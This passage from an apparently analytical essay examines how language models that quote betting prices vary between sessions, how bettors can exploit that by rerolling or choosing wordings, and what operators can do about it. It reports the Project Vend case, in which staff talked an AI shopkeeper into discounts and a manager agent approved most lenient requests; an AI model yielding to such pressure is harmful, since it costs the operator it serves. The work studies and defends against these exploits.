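We can infer even less from a single pair of quotes. Pettigrew shows that if an agent becomes certain of its evidence, its change of credence, however odd it looks, fits some randomized rule that is safe in this sense. A model that moves from 0.60 to 0.50 could be following a rule that allows 0.50 and 0.70. To show that the model is exploitable, we have to know what else it might have quoted.

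### Bets on the next quote

The theorem doesn't require Condi to have any credences about which later credences she will adopt, and her bets are all on the hurricane. A model that will also price tickets on its own next quote is in a worse position. Take the case with two possible quotes again, and suppose that Monday's is 0.50. The bettor makes up to three trades:

1. On Monday, the bettor buys a called-off bet on a strike from the model for 0.50. The bet stands only if Tuesday's quote is 0.70.
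2. Also on Monday, the bettor sells the model, for 0.10, a small ticket that pays 0.20 if Tuesday's quote is 0.70.
3. If Tuesday's quote is 0.70, the bettor sells the model a ticket on a strike for 0.70.

The small ticket is worth 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 to a model that knows the distribution. The bettor's gains are as follows.

| | Next quote 0.70, strike | Next quote 0.70, no strike | Next quote 0.50 |
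|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off bet, bought at 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Small ticket on a quote of 0.70, sold at 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Ticket on a strike, sold at 0.70 | −0.30 | +0.70 | no trade |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

If Monday's quote is 0.70 instead, the bettor sells the model a called-off bet for 0.70 that stands only if Tuesday's quote is 0.50. The bettor also sells it, for 0.10, a ticket that pays 0.20 if Tuesday's quote is 0.50. If Tuesday's quote is 0.50, the bettor then buys a strike ticket from the model at that price. The bettor again makes 0.10 in every case, so the model loses 0.10 whatever the quotes on Monday and Tuesday, and whether or not there is a strike.

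These bets differ from the bets against Delia only in the numbers and the direction of the trades. She lost 0.04, which is the 0.20 gap between her two prices multiplied by her 0.2 chance of reaching the later one. The model has the same gap but a 0.5 chance, so it loses 0.10.

The price of the called-off bet assumes that Monday's session treats the next quote as no evidence about a strike at the port. Its credence in a strike must stay at 0.50 even if it supposes that the next quote will be 0.70. This seems right for a model that knows the distribution its quotes are drawn from, because the random numbers that select its tokens have no connection with the port, but it is less clear for a model that doesn't know that distribution. For such a model, a quote of 0.70 on Tuesday would suggest that its sessions tend to give quotes above 0.50, and the average of many sessions may be a better guide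 to the chance of a strike than any one of them.

Given the premise, the bettor no longer has to stay out when Monday's quote is 0.60 and all three quotes are possible. At 0.60, they buy a called-off bet that stands only if Tuesday's quote is 0.70, and sell one that stands only if it is 0.50. They also sell the model, for about 0.067, a ticket that pays 0.10 if Tuesday's quote is anything other than 0.60. If the quote moves, they make 0.10 on the called-off bets and lose about 0.033 on the ticket. If it doesn't, they keep the price of the ticket. Their profit is about 0.067 in every case.

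Condi is vulnerable in the same way. Suppose she regards the choice between 0.70 and 0.80 as a coin toss with no bearing on the hurricane. Then her price for a bet on Panama City, conditional on the hurricane having hit Florida, is 0.75 however the coin lands. A bettor can arrange to buy this bet from her at 0.75 if she ends up at 0.80, and to sell it to her at 0.75 if she ends up at 0.70. If the hurricane hit Florida, the bettor makes 0.05 in either case by trading again at her new price. The bettor also sells her, for 0.04, a ticket that pays 0.05 if the hurricane hit Florida, and so makes 0.04 overall wherever it hit.

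This is consistent with Pettigrew's theorem. His proof shows that Condi *could* have credences about her own later opinions that would make sense of her rule. With those credences, she would take ending up at 0.80 as a reason to favour Panama City. If she instead thinks a coin toss decides her later opinion, she has different credences, and a bettor can use them against her.

### Why the variance must be zero

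In general, if a model satisfies Reflection, its current quote must equal the expected value of its next quote. Let p(r) be the probability that the present session assigns to a next quote of r. The present credence in a strike is the average of the credences conditional on each possible next quote, weighted by p(r). Under Reflection, the credence conditional on a next quote of r is r, so this average is the sum of p(r) × r, which is the expected next quote.

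If the draws are independent and the model knows their distribution, it expects the next quote to be the mean, m, whatever it has just quoted. It can satisfy Reflection at every draw only if it always quotes m, which requires the draws to have zero variance.

This proof doesn't need the premise that the next quote is no evidence about the strike, and the bettor can also do without it by using a simpler set of bets. Suppose Monday's quote is 0.50 and m is 0.60. On Monday, the bettor buys an ordinary strike ticket from the model for 0.50 and sells the model a contract that pays the amount of Tuesday's quote. The contract's fair price is 0.60, because the model expects it to pay that much. On Tuesday, the bettor sells the model a strike ticket at the new quote and uses the money to pay what they owe on the contract. The two strike tickets cancel out, and the bettor keeps 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.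 If Monday's quote is above m, the bettor reverses every trade. The guaranteed profit is the difference between Monday's quote and m.

In Goldstein's example, a model answers 30%, 10% or 20%, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 respectively. Its mean answer is 21%, which it never gives, so a bettor can exploit every possible first answer.

| First quote | Sure profit using the contract on the next quote | Sure profit using called-off bets |
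|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When the first quote is 0.20, the contract brings in almost nothing because 0.20 is close to the mean. The called-off bets still bring in 0.07, since the bettor can profit whether the next quote is higher or lower, but they require the premise about evidence. A model that accepts this premise violates Reflection even when it quotes exactly m, because its credence in a strike can't equal every possible next quote.

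### Correcting for noise

A model with information about the noise in its sessions might correct for it. Suppose that Monday's reasoning leads to 0.50, but the model has information that such sessions average 0.60 and that the difference is only sampling noise. It should then quote 0.60. If it makes this correction in every session, it always quotes 0.60, so the variance is zero. If it corrects only halfway each time, the quotes are 0.55 and 0.65, and the sure loss falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

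The model can still lose if only Monday's session makes the correction. Monday's quote of 0.60 equals the expected next quote, so the contract brings in nothing. But if Tuesday's session will quote either 0.50 or 0.70, a bettor can agree on Monday to buy at 0.60 on condition that the quote rises, and to sell at 0.60 on condition that it falls. Closing the position at Tuesday's quote then earns the bettor 0.10 either way. Monday's quote seems right, but the model loses because its next session will trade at a worse one.

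A new session also has no record of earlier answers from which to work out m, so someone would have to supply that information. An experiment in *From Drift to Coherence* suggests that doing so can help. When the model answered the same question repeatedly, its average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Much of this early drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers from independent runs. The researchers suggest that a list of past answers gives the model a summary of how much its own answers vary.

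Settled averages are necessary but not sufficient for the expected next credence to equal the present one. The experiment also measured token probabilities for multiple-choice answers, not betting quotes. And a model that can see its previous answers is no longer making independent redraws.

### False beliefs about later quotes

The model can also avoid a sure loss if one session wrongly predicts the quotes of later ones. Suppose the model quotes 0.50 on Monday and is certain it will quote 0.50 again on Tuesday, when Tuesday's quote is equally likely to be 0.50 or 0.70. On Monday, the model will pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if Tuesday's quote is 0.70, so the bettor can't collect the 0.10 that made the profit certain. The bettor can still buy a strike ticket on Monday and sell it on Tuesday, which makes 0.20 half the time and otherwise breaks even.

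A sure loss depends on the session's expected value for the next quote, whether or not that value is accurate. If Monday's session quotes 0.50 and its expected value for Tuesday's quote is mistakenly 0.52, the bettor can sell it the contract on Tuesday's quote for 0.52 and be certain of making 0.02, even if Monday's session gave probability zero to the quote that Tuesday's session produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people who violate Reflection, who are open to a sure loss whatever credences they later have.

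The session that expects no change escapes the charge of irrationality only because it doesn't know that the next quote will be random. A bettor who does know this makes 0.10 on average, much as someone who has seen a coin land can profit from people who haven't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2020 proposal by Pettigrew, on which a Dutch book reveals irrationality only if the agent loses in every situation it considers possible. The mistaken session passes this test because the only next quote it considers possible is 0.50, and in that case it loses nothing.

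### Refusing bets about oneself

A model could also decline to bet on its own quotes, and there is some reason to distrust such bets. Mahtani describes Charlotte, who has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city but is only 0.8 confident that this is her credence. A bettor who can see her credences buys from her, for 0.80, a ticket that pays 1 if her credence is 0.75, and makes a sure profit of 0.20. Charlotte's loss need not mean she is incoherent, since people can be coherent without knowing their own minds perfectly.

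The redrawing model also passes Mahtani's test for coherence, which reinterprets the sentences that the bets are about. If "quote" meant something else, the sentence "Tuesday's quote is 0.70" could be false even though the model trades at 0.70 on Tuesday. The called-off bet would then be void, and the model would lose 0.10 on the small ticket but gain 0.30 on the strike ticket if there was a strike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pust argued in 2021 that Mahtani's account of a sentence's logical form is too narrow and that, on a better account, cases of self-doubt would count as incoherent.

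If the model refuses these bets, the bettor has only plain tickets and can no longer guarantee a profit in two sessions, but the model's average loss doesn't fall. After a quote of 0.50 on Monday, a bettor who buys a strike ticket and sells it on Tuesday makes either 0.20 or nothing, an average of 0.10. Adding a fairly priced ticket on the next quote makes that 0.10 certain without changing the average. The bettor could also buy the same protection from someone else, who would pay them 0.10 if Tuesday's quote was 0.50 and collect 0.10 if it was 0.70. The bettor would then be sure of making 0.10, while the model would still lose either 0.20 or nothing. A bettor with more than two sessions may not need protection, since they can keep asking until the price rises.

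### The cost of a random rule

Pettigrew also compares random rules by how well an agent expects them to guide its later decisions. By the agent's starting credences, conditionalization never does worse than a random rule, and for some decisions it does better. If no evidence arrives, conditionalization means keeping the same credence. For example, suppose a model quotes 0.60 for a strike on Monday and must decide on Tuesday whether to buy insurance that costs 0.65 and pays 1 if the strike happens. By Monday's quote, buying it would lose 0.05 on average, so a model that kept its quote at 0.60 would not buy it. If Tuesday's quote is instead equally likely to be 0.50 or 0.70, the model will buy the insurance half the time, for an expected loss of 0.025.

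This result depends on how one scores a random rule. Pettigrew gets it by averaging, for each way the world might be, over the credences the agent might adopt. The chance of adopting each credence depends only on the evidence, so a quote of 0.70 is no more likely when a strike is coming than when it isn't. Alternatively, each possibility could specify both whether there is a strike and which credence the agent adopts. The starting credences could then treat a quote of 0.70 as a sign that a strike is coming, and a random rule could be as good as any other. Pettigrew sees no argument that rules out this second way of scoring, so he doesn't conclude that random updating is irrational.

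The first way of scoring seems the better fit for a language model that knows its own distribution. Such a model would expect the higher quote to come up more often before a strike only if it believed that the random numbers used in sampling depend on what happens at the port.

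## Asking again until the price is favourable, and what limits the profit

With more than two sessions, a bettor can reroll, which means asking the same question in new sessions and acting only on the quotes they like. Rerolling can be profitable even when the evidence never changes and the model's quotes are right on average.

Suppose the chance of a port strike is 0.60, and the model quotes 0.50, 0.60 or 0.70 with equal probability. Someone who always buys a ticket at the first quote pays 0.60 on average for something worth 0.60. If they instead buy only when the quote is 0.50, they gain 0.10 on average with every purchase. The model's quotes are equally accurate in both cases, and the profit comes from trading only on the low ones.

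A person who knows the mean can profit from a single quote by choosing whether to buy, sell or leave. They gain 0.10 on average whenever the quote isn't 0.60, or about 0.067 per session. How much more they can make by asking again depends mainly on whether the earlier quotes are still available.

### When old quotes stay open

Suppose the operator honours every quote the model has given. The bettor opens several sessions, compares the quotes, then buys a ticket at the lowest price and sells one at the highest. The payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps the difference without needing to know the chance of a strike or the distribution of the quotes. The bettor places both bets after seeing both prices, so this is an ordinary Dutch book, not a diachronic one.

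The table gives average results for quotes that roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.05, so about two-thirds of them fall between 0.55 and 0.65.

| Sessions | Lowest quote | Highest quote | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.628 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.523 | 0.677 | 0.154 |
| 100 | 0.475 | 0.725 | 0.251 |
| 1,000 | 0.438 | 0.762 | 0.324 |

The range grows slowly, increasing by only 0.073 between 100 sessions and 1,000. It can also stop growing. If the model only quotes 0.50 or 0.70, the range can't exceed 0.20, and it already averages 0.19 after five sessions. There is a 1 in 16 chance that those five quotes are all the same, in which case the bettor makes nothing. So the bettor never loses, but is certain to profit only once two different quotes are available.

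These figures are for one ticket bought and one sold. Andrews and Sarkar measure arbitrage profit per unit of total stake, which makes it half the range. They show that this profit equals the distance from the quotes to the nearest coherent list, where distance is the largest change made to any single quote. Here a coherent list repeats one number, and in the nearest such list that number is halfway between the lowest and highest quotes.

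### When each quote expires

If a quote lapses at the end of its session, the bettor has to take a position before seeing the next price. Suppose they know nothing about the distribution, buy a ticket at the first quote and wait for a higher one. After nine more sessions, they are still waiting only if the first of the ten quotes was the highest. Each of the ten was equally likely to be the highest (ignoring ties), so the chance is 1 in 10. After 99 more sessions, it is 1 in 100. With unlimited sessions, a higher quote eventually comes with probability 1, but the chance of still waiting falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite.

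A bettor who knows the median quote does far better by buying if the first quote is below the median and selling if it is above. Each later session then has at least an even chance of bringing a better price, and the average wait is about 1.4 sessions.

The first better price may be only slightly better. With the normal quotes in the table, a bettor who wants to make at least 0.10 can wait for a quote outside the range from 0.55 to 0.65, trade, and then wait for a quote beyond the opposite limit. This takes about 9.5 sessions on average. Making at least 0.20 this way takes about 66 sessions.

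As with two sessions, no fixed number of sessions guarantees a profit, because every later quote may repeat the first. The port bettor is like a gambler who doubles the stake after each loss and is sure to win eventually, given unlimited time and money. But the port bettor holds at most one ticket, so they need unlimited time but not unlimited money. Their time is limited because the question expires at the end of next month, and real news may move the price against them before then.

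### When one good answer is enough

Many people who ask for a price want to trade in only one direction. A shipping company might want insurance that pays 1 if there is a strike, and buy it from an operator whose model sets the price. If the company waits for a quote of 0.50 or less, where 0.50 is two standard deviations below the mean, it needs about 44 sessions on average.

Asking repeatedly also works when the model answers yes or no to a proposed bet. If the model accepts a bet in only 2% of sessions, the chance that it accepts at least once in 100 sessions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Yet the model would look safe in a test where it refused the bet 49 times out of 50.

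Economists call this adverse selection. The other side chooses which trades happen, so they happen at prices worse for the operator than its average quote. This is not a Dutch book, because if there is no strike, the operator keeps the 0.50 the company paid. The operator loses only on average, and only if the model's mean quote is about right. If the true chance of a strike were 0.45, the company would have overpaid, even after 44 sessions.

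Adverse selection can also occur when each customer asks only once. Suppose many customers know that a ticket is worth 0.60, and each buys only if the quote is lower. With the normally distributed quotes above, the operator loses about 0.02 per session on average, although its logs would show a mean quote of 0.60 and no repeat requests.

No research paper appears to document anyone rerolling a deployed pricing, negotiating or trading agent for profit, although news reports or company records might. The nearest documented case is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop for the company's staff. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, employees talked Claudius into giving out discount codes, then used the discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. In the second phase, some tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price.

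The employees persuaded Claudius by giving it new text to respond to, whereas someone who rerolls sends the same text again until the answer is more favourable. But some of the remedies would apply to either. Anthropic gave Claudius customer records and made it check prices and delivery times with research tools before quoting, which tended to raise its prices. Adding a second agent as a manager worked less well. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks it shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

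### A gap between the buying and selling prices

Dealers usually protect themselves with a spread, the gap between the price at which they buy a ticket and the higher price at which they sell one. If the model buys at 0.05 below its quote and sells at 0.05 above, a bettor who finds quotes of 0.50 and 0.70 buys at 0.55 and sells at 0.65, making 0.10 instead of 0.20. The profit is the range minus the spread, and the bettor doesn't trade if that is negative. With a spread of 0.10, the average profit from 100 open quotes falls from 0.251 to about 0.151. After two sessions, the range exceeds the spread about 16% of the time.

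*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates a version of the general condition that the statistician Peter Walley gave in 1991. A set of price intervals avoids sure loss if and only if some coherent set of probabilities fits inside all of them. For repeated quotes on one proposition, the intervals must therefore have a point in common. Quotes of 0.50 and 0.60 with a spread of 0.10 give intervals from 0.45 to 0.55 and from 0.55 to 0.65, which share the point 0.55. If a third session quotes 0.62, its interval starts at 0.57, and a bettor can buy at 0.55 from the first session and sell at 0.57 to the third.

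The condition also covers related propositions. A model that gives 0.60 to a strike and 0.50 to no strike is open to a Dutch book at those prices. With a spread of 0.10, the model is safe from a Dutch book because its intervals contain the probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1.

A spread also slows down customers who want one cheap ticket. To pay 0.50 or less, the shipping company now needs a quote of 0.45 or less, which takes about 740 sessions on average instead of 44.

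But this protection also turns away honest customers. Someone with good grounds for putting the chance of a strike at 0.64 has no reason to buy from a model that quotes 0.60 but sells at 0.65. An agent that buys only at 0 and sells only at 1 always satisfies Walley's condition but is of no use to anyone. Dragonevskiy, who wants to train models to quote intervals, therefore proposes balancing the bettors who force intervals wider with a scoring rule that rewards narrower ones.

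### Averaging several answers

An operator can run the model k times for each request and quote the average. If the runs are independent, this divides the standard deviation of the quotes by the square root of k. With 25 runs, the standard deviation falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the average range over 100 quotes falls from 0.251 to 0.050. The spread needed to cover the average range would therefore fall from about 0.25 to 0.05.

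This uses more computing, since every customer's request takes 25 runs. A bettor who asks 100 times makes the operator do 2,500 runs. Halving the range again would take 100 runs per quote.

Unlike a spread, averaging gives honest customers a better price. Andrews and Sarkar also show that the arbitrage profit against a set of related quotes, once averaged, is never more than the average of the profits against the separate sets. In their test the gains were modest because the model's answers hardly varied. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the runs share, so if a strike is 0.05 too high in every run, it is also 0.05 too high in the average.

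### Greedy selection and fixed seeds

Stopping the output from varying would be easier. An operator can set the temperature to 0, which makes selection greedy, or keep sampling but fix the seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator, so that every session gets the same draws. Either way, an identical prompt should in theory always produce the same quote.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

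The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the result. For example, if it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the order of addition depends partly on the size of the batch. Traffic from other customers can therefore change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, that can swap them, and everything after the swap may differ.

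Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the two leading tokens have to be for batching to change which one comes first. They ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and its top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading tokens were closest. At one text length, batching made no difference to the same family's scores at any batch size they tried, but at a slightly shorter length it changed more than half of them at two of the three sizes. An operator who tested only the longer text would have missed the problem.

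Long reasoning gives small differences more chances to affect the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy selection on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12. Higher-precision arithmetic nearly eliminated the variation.

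A fixed seed has the same weakness, because rounding changes the token probabilities to which the software applies its random draws. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these changes are negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model were about equally likely to answer 0.50 or 0.60, the probabilities of the leading tokens would fall in that middle range. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a seed reproduces an answer if the model, the prompt and the computing conditions are all the same. A customer of a managed service usually can't ensure that they are.

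Operators who run their own servers can stop batching from changing the answers. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the arithmetic programs with ones that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate speed test, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new programs, or 42 after some tuning. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), model-serving software has begun to adopt such programs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead used training to widen the gap between the top two tokens. The share of answers that changed with batching fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

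It is unclear how much of this would show up in quoted prices, because these experiments compared texts, token probabilities and test scores. Different texts can end with the same number, just as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" can both be correct answers to the same question.

A model whose answers are perfectly repeatable can still set bad prices, because its most likely answer may be a poor estimate. In Goldstein's example, greedy selection always gives 30%, although the model's answers average 21%. If 21% is about right, anyone can keep selling the model tickets at 0.30 and gain an average of 0.09 on each.

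Repeatability applies only to identical prompts. If one wording of a question reliably brings a low price and another a high one, a bettor doesn't have to rely on luck. Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect such differences, using the example of a model trained on equal amounts of text by two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it, with 60% of each author's writing in a characteristic style. A model that has learned this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.60 when the question is in the first author's style and 0.40 when it is in the second's. A bettor who asks in both styles can buy at 0.40, sell at 0.60 and keep 0.20. Dragonevskiy grants that style is evidence about who is writing within the training text, but a bettor can choose a style at will, and that choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

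### Keeping a record of quotes and positions

The operator could instead store the model's first answer and give it to everyone who asks the same question. This eliminates rerolling, because the bettor gets the same quote every time, and it requires only one run.

If the operator stores the first quote, every later customer gets the same error. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a single quote is about 0.04 from the mean on average, and it may be much further away. Suppose the first quote is 0.50 when a ticket is worth 0.60. If 100 customers each buy one ticket at the stored price, the operator loses 10 on average. If each had accepted whatever a new session quoted, the high and low quotes would have balanced out. The operator can reduce the error by storing the average of several runs. With 25 runs, the stored quote is about 0.008 from the mean on average, and the operator pays for those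 runs once per question instead of once per request.

A stored quote also goes out of date. Suppose the record says 0.60, and the union and the port then sign a wage deal that cuts the chance of a strike to 0.10. Anyone who has seen the news can sell the model tickets worth 0.10 for 0.60. The operator has to update the record, but if it reruns the model for every piece of news, a customer can reroll again by mentioning a trivial news item in each session. Ten such items would produce ten new draws. The operator therefore has to decide which news matters, and whether to adjust the old quote, which carries forward any error in it, or work out a new one, which adds fresh noise unless the operator averages again.

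In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, act as a broker hiring trucks in simulated negotiations. A broker normally raises its offer as the talks go on, and truckers take a lower offer as bad faith. The researchers changed the broker's target price partway through each negotiation, and the model went back on an earlier offer 2.64 times per negotiation on average, within a single conversation. They deliberately didn't instruct the model to avoid this, so a model with better instructions might do it less often.

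The researchers also tested a fixed formula that stores the last offer and adjusts to each new target without going below that offer, so it never retracts one. It saved the broker more money than the model did, and the difference in their deal rates was not statistically significant. In 3.2% of the formula's 21,000 negotiations in the main experiment, the target fell below what it had already offered, and it held its offer. Of those negotiations, 29.7% ended in a deal, compared with 65.1% overall. The fall in the target may explain some of that gap, since it would make a deal harder to reach under any rule. Still, a broker that holds its offer may pay more than its current target.

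A record of open positions helps the operator catch a different mistake, which is locking in a loss when the evidence has not changed. If the model has bought a strike ticket at 0.70 and a new session is about to sell one at 0.50, the operator can see from the record that the two trades together lose 0.20 whether or not the port strikes, and can block the sale. Blocking it makes sense only if the evidence is the same for both trades. After a wage deal, selling the ticket at 0.10 may be right, even though it locks in a loss of 0.60. A rule against ever locking in a loss would force the model to keep every ticket that bad news had made nearly worthless.

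The record also has to link related questions, since a stored price for "strike" is little help if the bettor can get an inconsistent one for "no strike". Dragonevskiy notes that checking a whole list of logically related quotes for coherence is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the list grows. Checking small groups of quotes is manageable but can miss a Dutch book that needs many bets.

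### Limits on questions and stakes

Because the range grows slowly, a limit on the number of questions has to be strict to have much effect. Cutting a bettor from 100 sessions to 10 still leaves an average range of 0.154, while a limit of two reduces it to 0.056. A limit works better against someone waiting for a rare answer. If a bet has a 2% chance of being accepted in each session, the chance of getting it accepted at least once falls from 87% in 100 sessions to 18% in 10 and 4% in two. A bettor with several accounts can get around either limit, and a limit per customer does not stop many customers from each asking once and taking only the cheap quotes.

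A limit on stakes caps the total loss without changing the loss on each ticket. If each open quote covers only one ticket, a bettor with ten quotes buys at the five lowest and sells at the five highest, for an average profit of about 0.37. Without the limit, the bettor could trade any number of tickets at the two extreme quotes and make 0.154 on every pair. The limit also stops a customer who really needs a lot of insurance from buying it.

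The operator could also charge a fee for each session. Suppose the fee is 0.005 and the shipping company knows the distribution of quotes. Its best plan is to accept the first quote below about 0.555, because once it has such a quote, another session costs more than it is likely to save. On average, the company asks between five and six times and pays about 0.528 for the ticket and 0.027 in fees. It still gains 0.045 at the operator's expense. A higher fee would reduce this gain, but customers who ask only once would also have to pay it.

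## How much real models' probabilities vary between sessions

The port example assumed that a model's quotes have a standard deviation of 0.05. Measuring the real figure requires submitting an identical prompt many times and recording the answers. In many experiments, researchers instead ask a model about several related events, each in its own session, and check whether the answers are consistent. Inconsistent answers may come from sampling, the wording, or a mistake the model makes every time. A bettor can profit from any of these, but only sampling makes a quote vary when the same prompt is repeated.

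### The same prompt more than once

Zhu and Griffiths repeatedly asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 2 models for probabilities about the weather in England and political events in 2025. Each model had to reply with only a number, so it couldn't reason in writing first. Quotes varied most when their average was close to 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. People show the same pattern when psychologists ask them for the same probability several times. Quotes from the models with more parameters varied less.

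Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a theory of human judgment, the Bayesian Sampler, may fit language models too. On this theory, a person estimating an event's probability calls to mind N cases, counts the x cases in which the event happens, and answers (x + β)/(N + 2β). The constant β pulls every answer towards 0.5. If the underlying probability is θ, the answers have variance Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)², which is largest when θ is 0.5. With N = 10 and β = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.13 when θ is 0.6 and about 0.06 when θ is 0.95.

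The same formula produces an error that no number of redraws would remove. Suppose there will be at most one strike next month, with an underlying probability of 0.3 that it begins in the first half and 0.3 that it begins in the second, so 0.6 for the month. The average answers are 0.333, 0.333 and 0.583, and the two halves add up to 0.083 too much. (Zhu and Griffiths couldn't tell from their data whether this theory or a rival one, in which noise corrupts the remembered cases, describes the models better.)

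Newer measurements are mixed. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model three times, with the same input, for a forecast to match each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between survey responses and 4% between repeated calls. The 4% share doesn't by itself show that the noise is small, because it depends on how much the questions differ from one another. If a model's average quotes for a set of questions had a standard deviation of 0.25, and redraws made up 4% of the total variance, the redraws would have a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as in the port example.

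In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found considerable variation in a forecasting system built on language models. When they took a single forecast per question, the system's average score over 1,610 questions was still highly variable. If the noise in each question's score is independent, an average of that many scores varies about 40 times less than a single score, so the individual forecasts must have varied a good deal. They settled on ten forecasts per question, though the first few gave most of the benefit.

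### Linked questions, one to a session

Daniel Paleka and co-authors (2025) built tests of whether a model's forecasts for logically linked questions are consistent. One test compares the forecasts for an event and its negation, and others involve conjunctions and conditional probabilities. They measured violations by a kind of arbitrage profit. Andrews reports in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that they found substantial violations even in models that reason at length, and that more consistent models tended to forecast more accurately.

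Those tests check selected relations between forecasts, while Andrews and Sarkar look for the best possible Dutch book against a whole list of quotes. They drew 100 stock-days (one company's share on one date) from August to December 2025 and showed each model the share's previous 60 daily returns, but not the company's name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "in the lowest range" and "not in the lowest range". They asked the model about each event in an independent session, as if 14 users had each asked one question. Across 15 models and many variations of the prompt, they collected 365,100 responses.

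Andrews and Sarkar find the arbitrage profit with a linear program. It calculates how the bettor should divide one unit of stake among the 14 tickets, buying some and selling others, to make the worst outcome as good as possible.

In one of the worst cases reported, a model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 (in standard deviations), 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but come to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps a third of the gap, or about 0.011. When a model gives two quotes for the same proposition, the bettor's profit is half the difference, so quotes of 0.50 and 0.60 for a strike give 0.05.

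The model's three quotes equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. Since the prompt listed 60 past returns, the model probably counted how many fell in each range. The first two counts add up to 47, two short of the third, so the contradiction looks more like a counting error than a conflict between two views of the share.

GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit of the 15 models, at 0.002067 per unit of stake, although the others included much newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding can't account for the average, because the models gave probabilities to four decimal places.

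Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.1994. On average, making one of its lists coherent would require moving at least one quote by about 0.2. Two redraws of one question would have to be 0.4 apart to give the same profit. The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, the average squared difference between a quote and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and the more coherent models were generally more accurate.

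Adding more connections between events raised the profit. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two shares and included joint events, such as both shares falling in their lowest range, the profit rose by about 0.0024, partly because a bettor with more tickets has more ways to win. But the profit was also higher when they kept the list at eight events and only made those events more closely connected.

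### How much of the inconsistency is random

Sampling alone can make related quotes inconsistent. Suppose a model's quotes for "strike" and "no strike" are coherent on average, but each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their sum then differs from 1 by about 0.056 on average, which gives a bettor a profit of 0.028 per unit of stake, more than ten times the profit against GPT-OSS-120B.

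Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B every question five times with different seeds, which let them check whether sampling caused the contradictions. The five answers matched for 95% of the questions, and averaging them reduced the profit only modestly. Averaging should have removed much more if sampling were the cause, so most of this model's incoherence comes from answers that conflict in the same way every time.

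A fixed conflict between quotes is more useful to a bettor than a random one. A bettor who knows that the quote for a narrow range will always be too low relative to the quote for a wide one knows which ticket to buy and which to sell before opening either session, and doesn't need old quotes to stay open.

Zhu and Griffiths saw something similar in older models. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the average inconsistency only slightly, so most of it was already present at temperature 0, where the models pick their most likely answers.

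The 95% may not generalize. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B as their main model because early trials suggested that it was unusually coherent. They asked the other 14 models each question only once, so it is unclear how much of Mistral's 0.1994 is noise. Counting entries in a list also leaves a model less room to vary than weighing news about a port.

Some of their other results fit the idea that counting steadied the answers. The profit fell when they included the counts in the prompt, and rose sharply when they instructed the model to work out the proportions itself and then adjust them by judgment. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 for the return on a single day two, five or ten years away, where the last 60 days are a poor guide. That is roughly four times the figure for the next day. None of these results directly measures variation between redraws.

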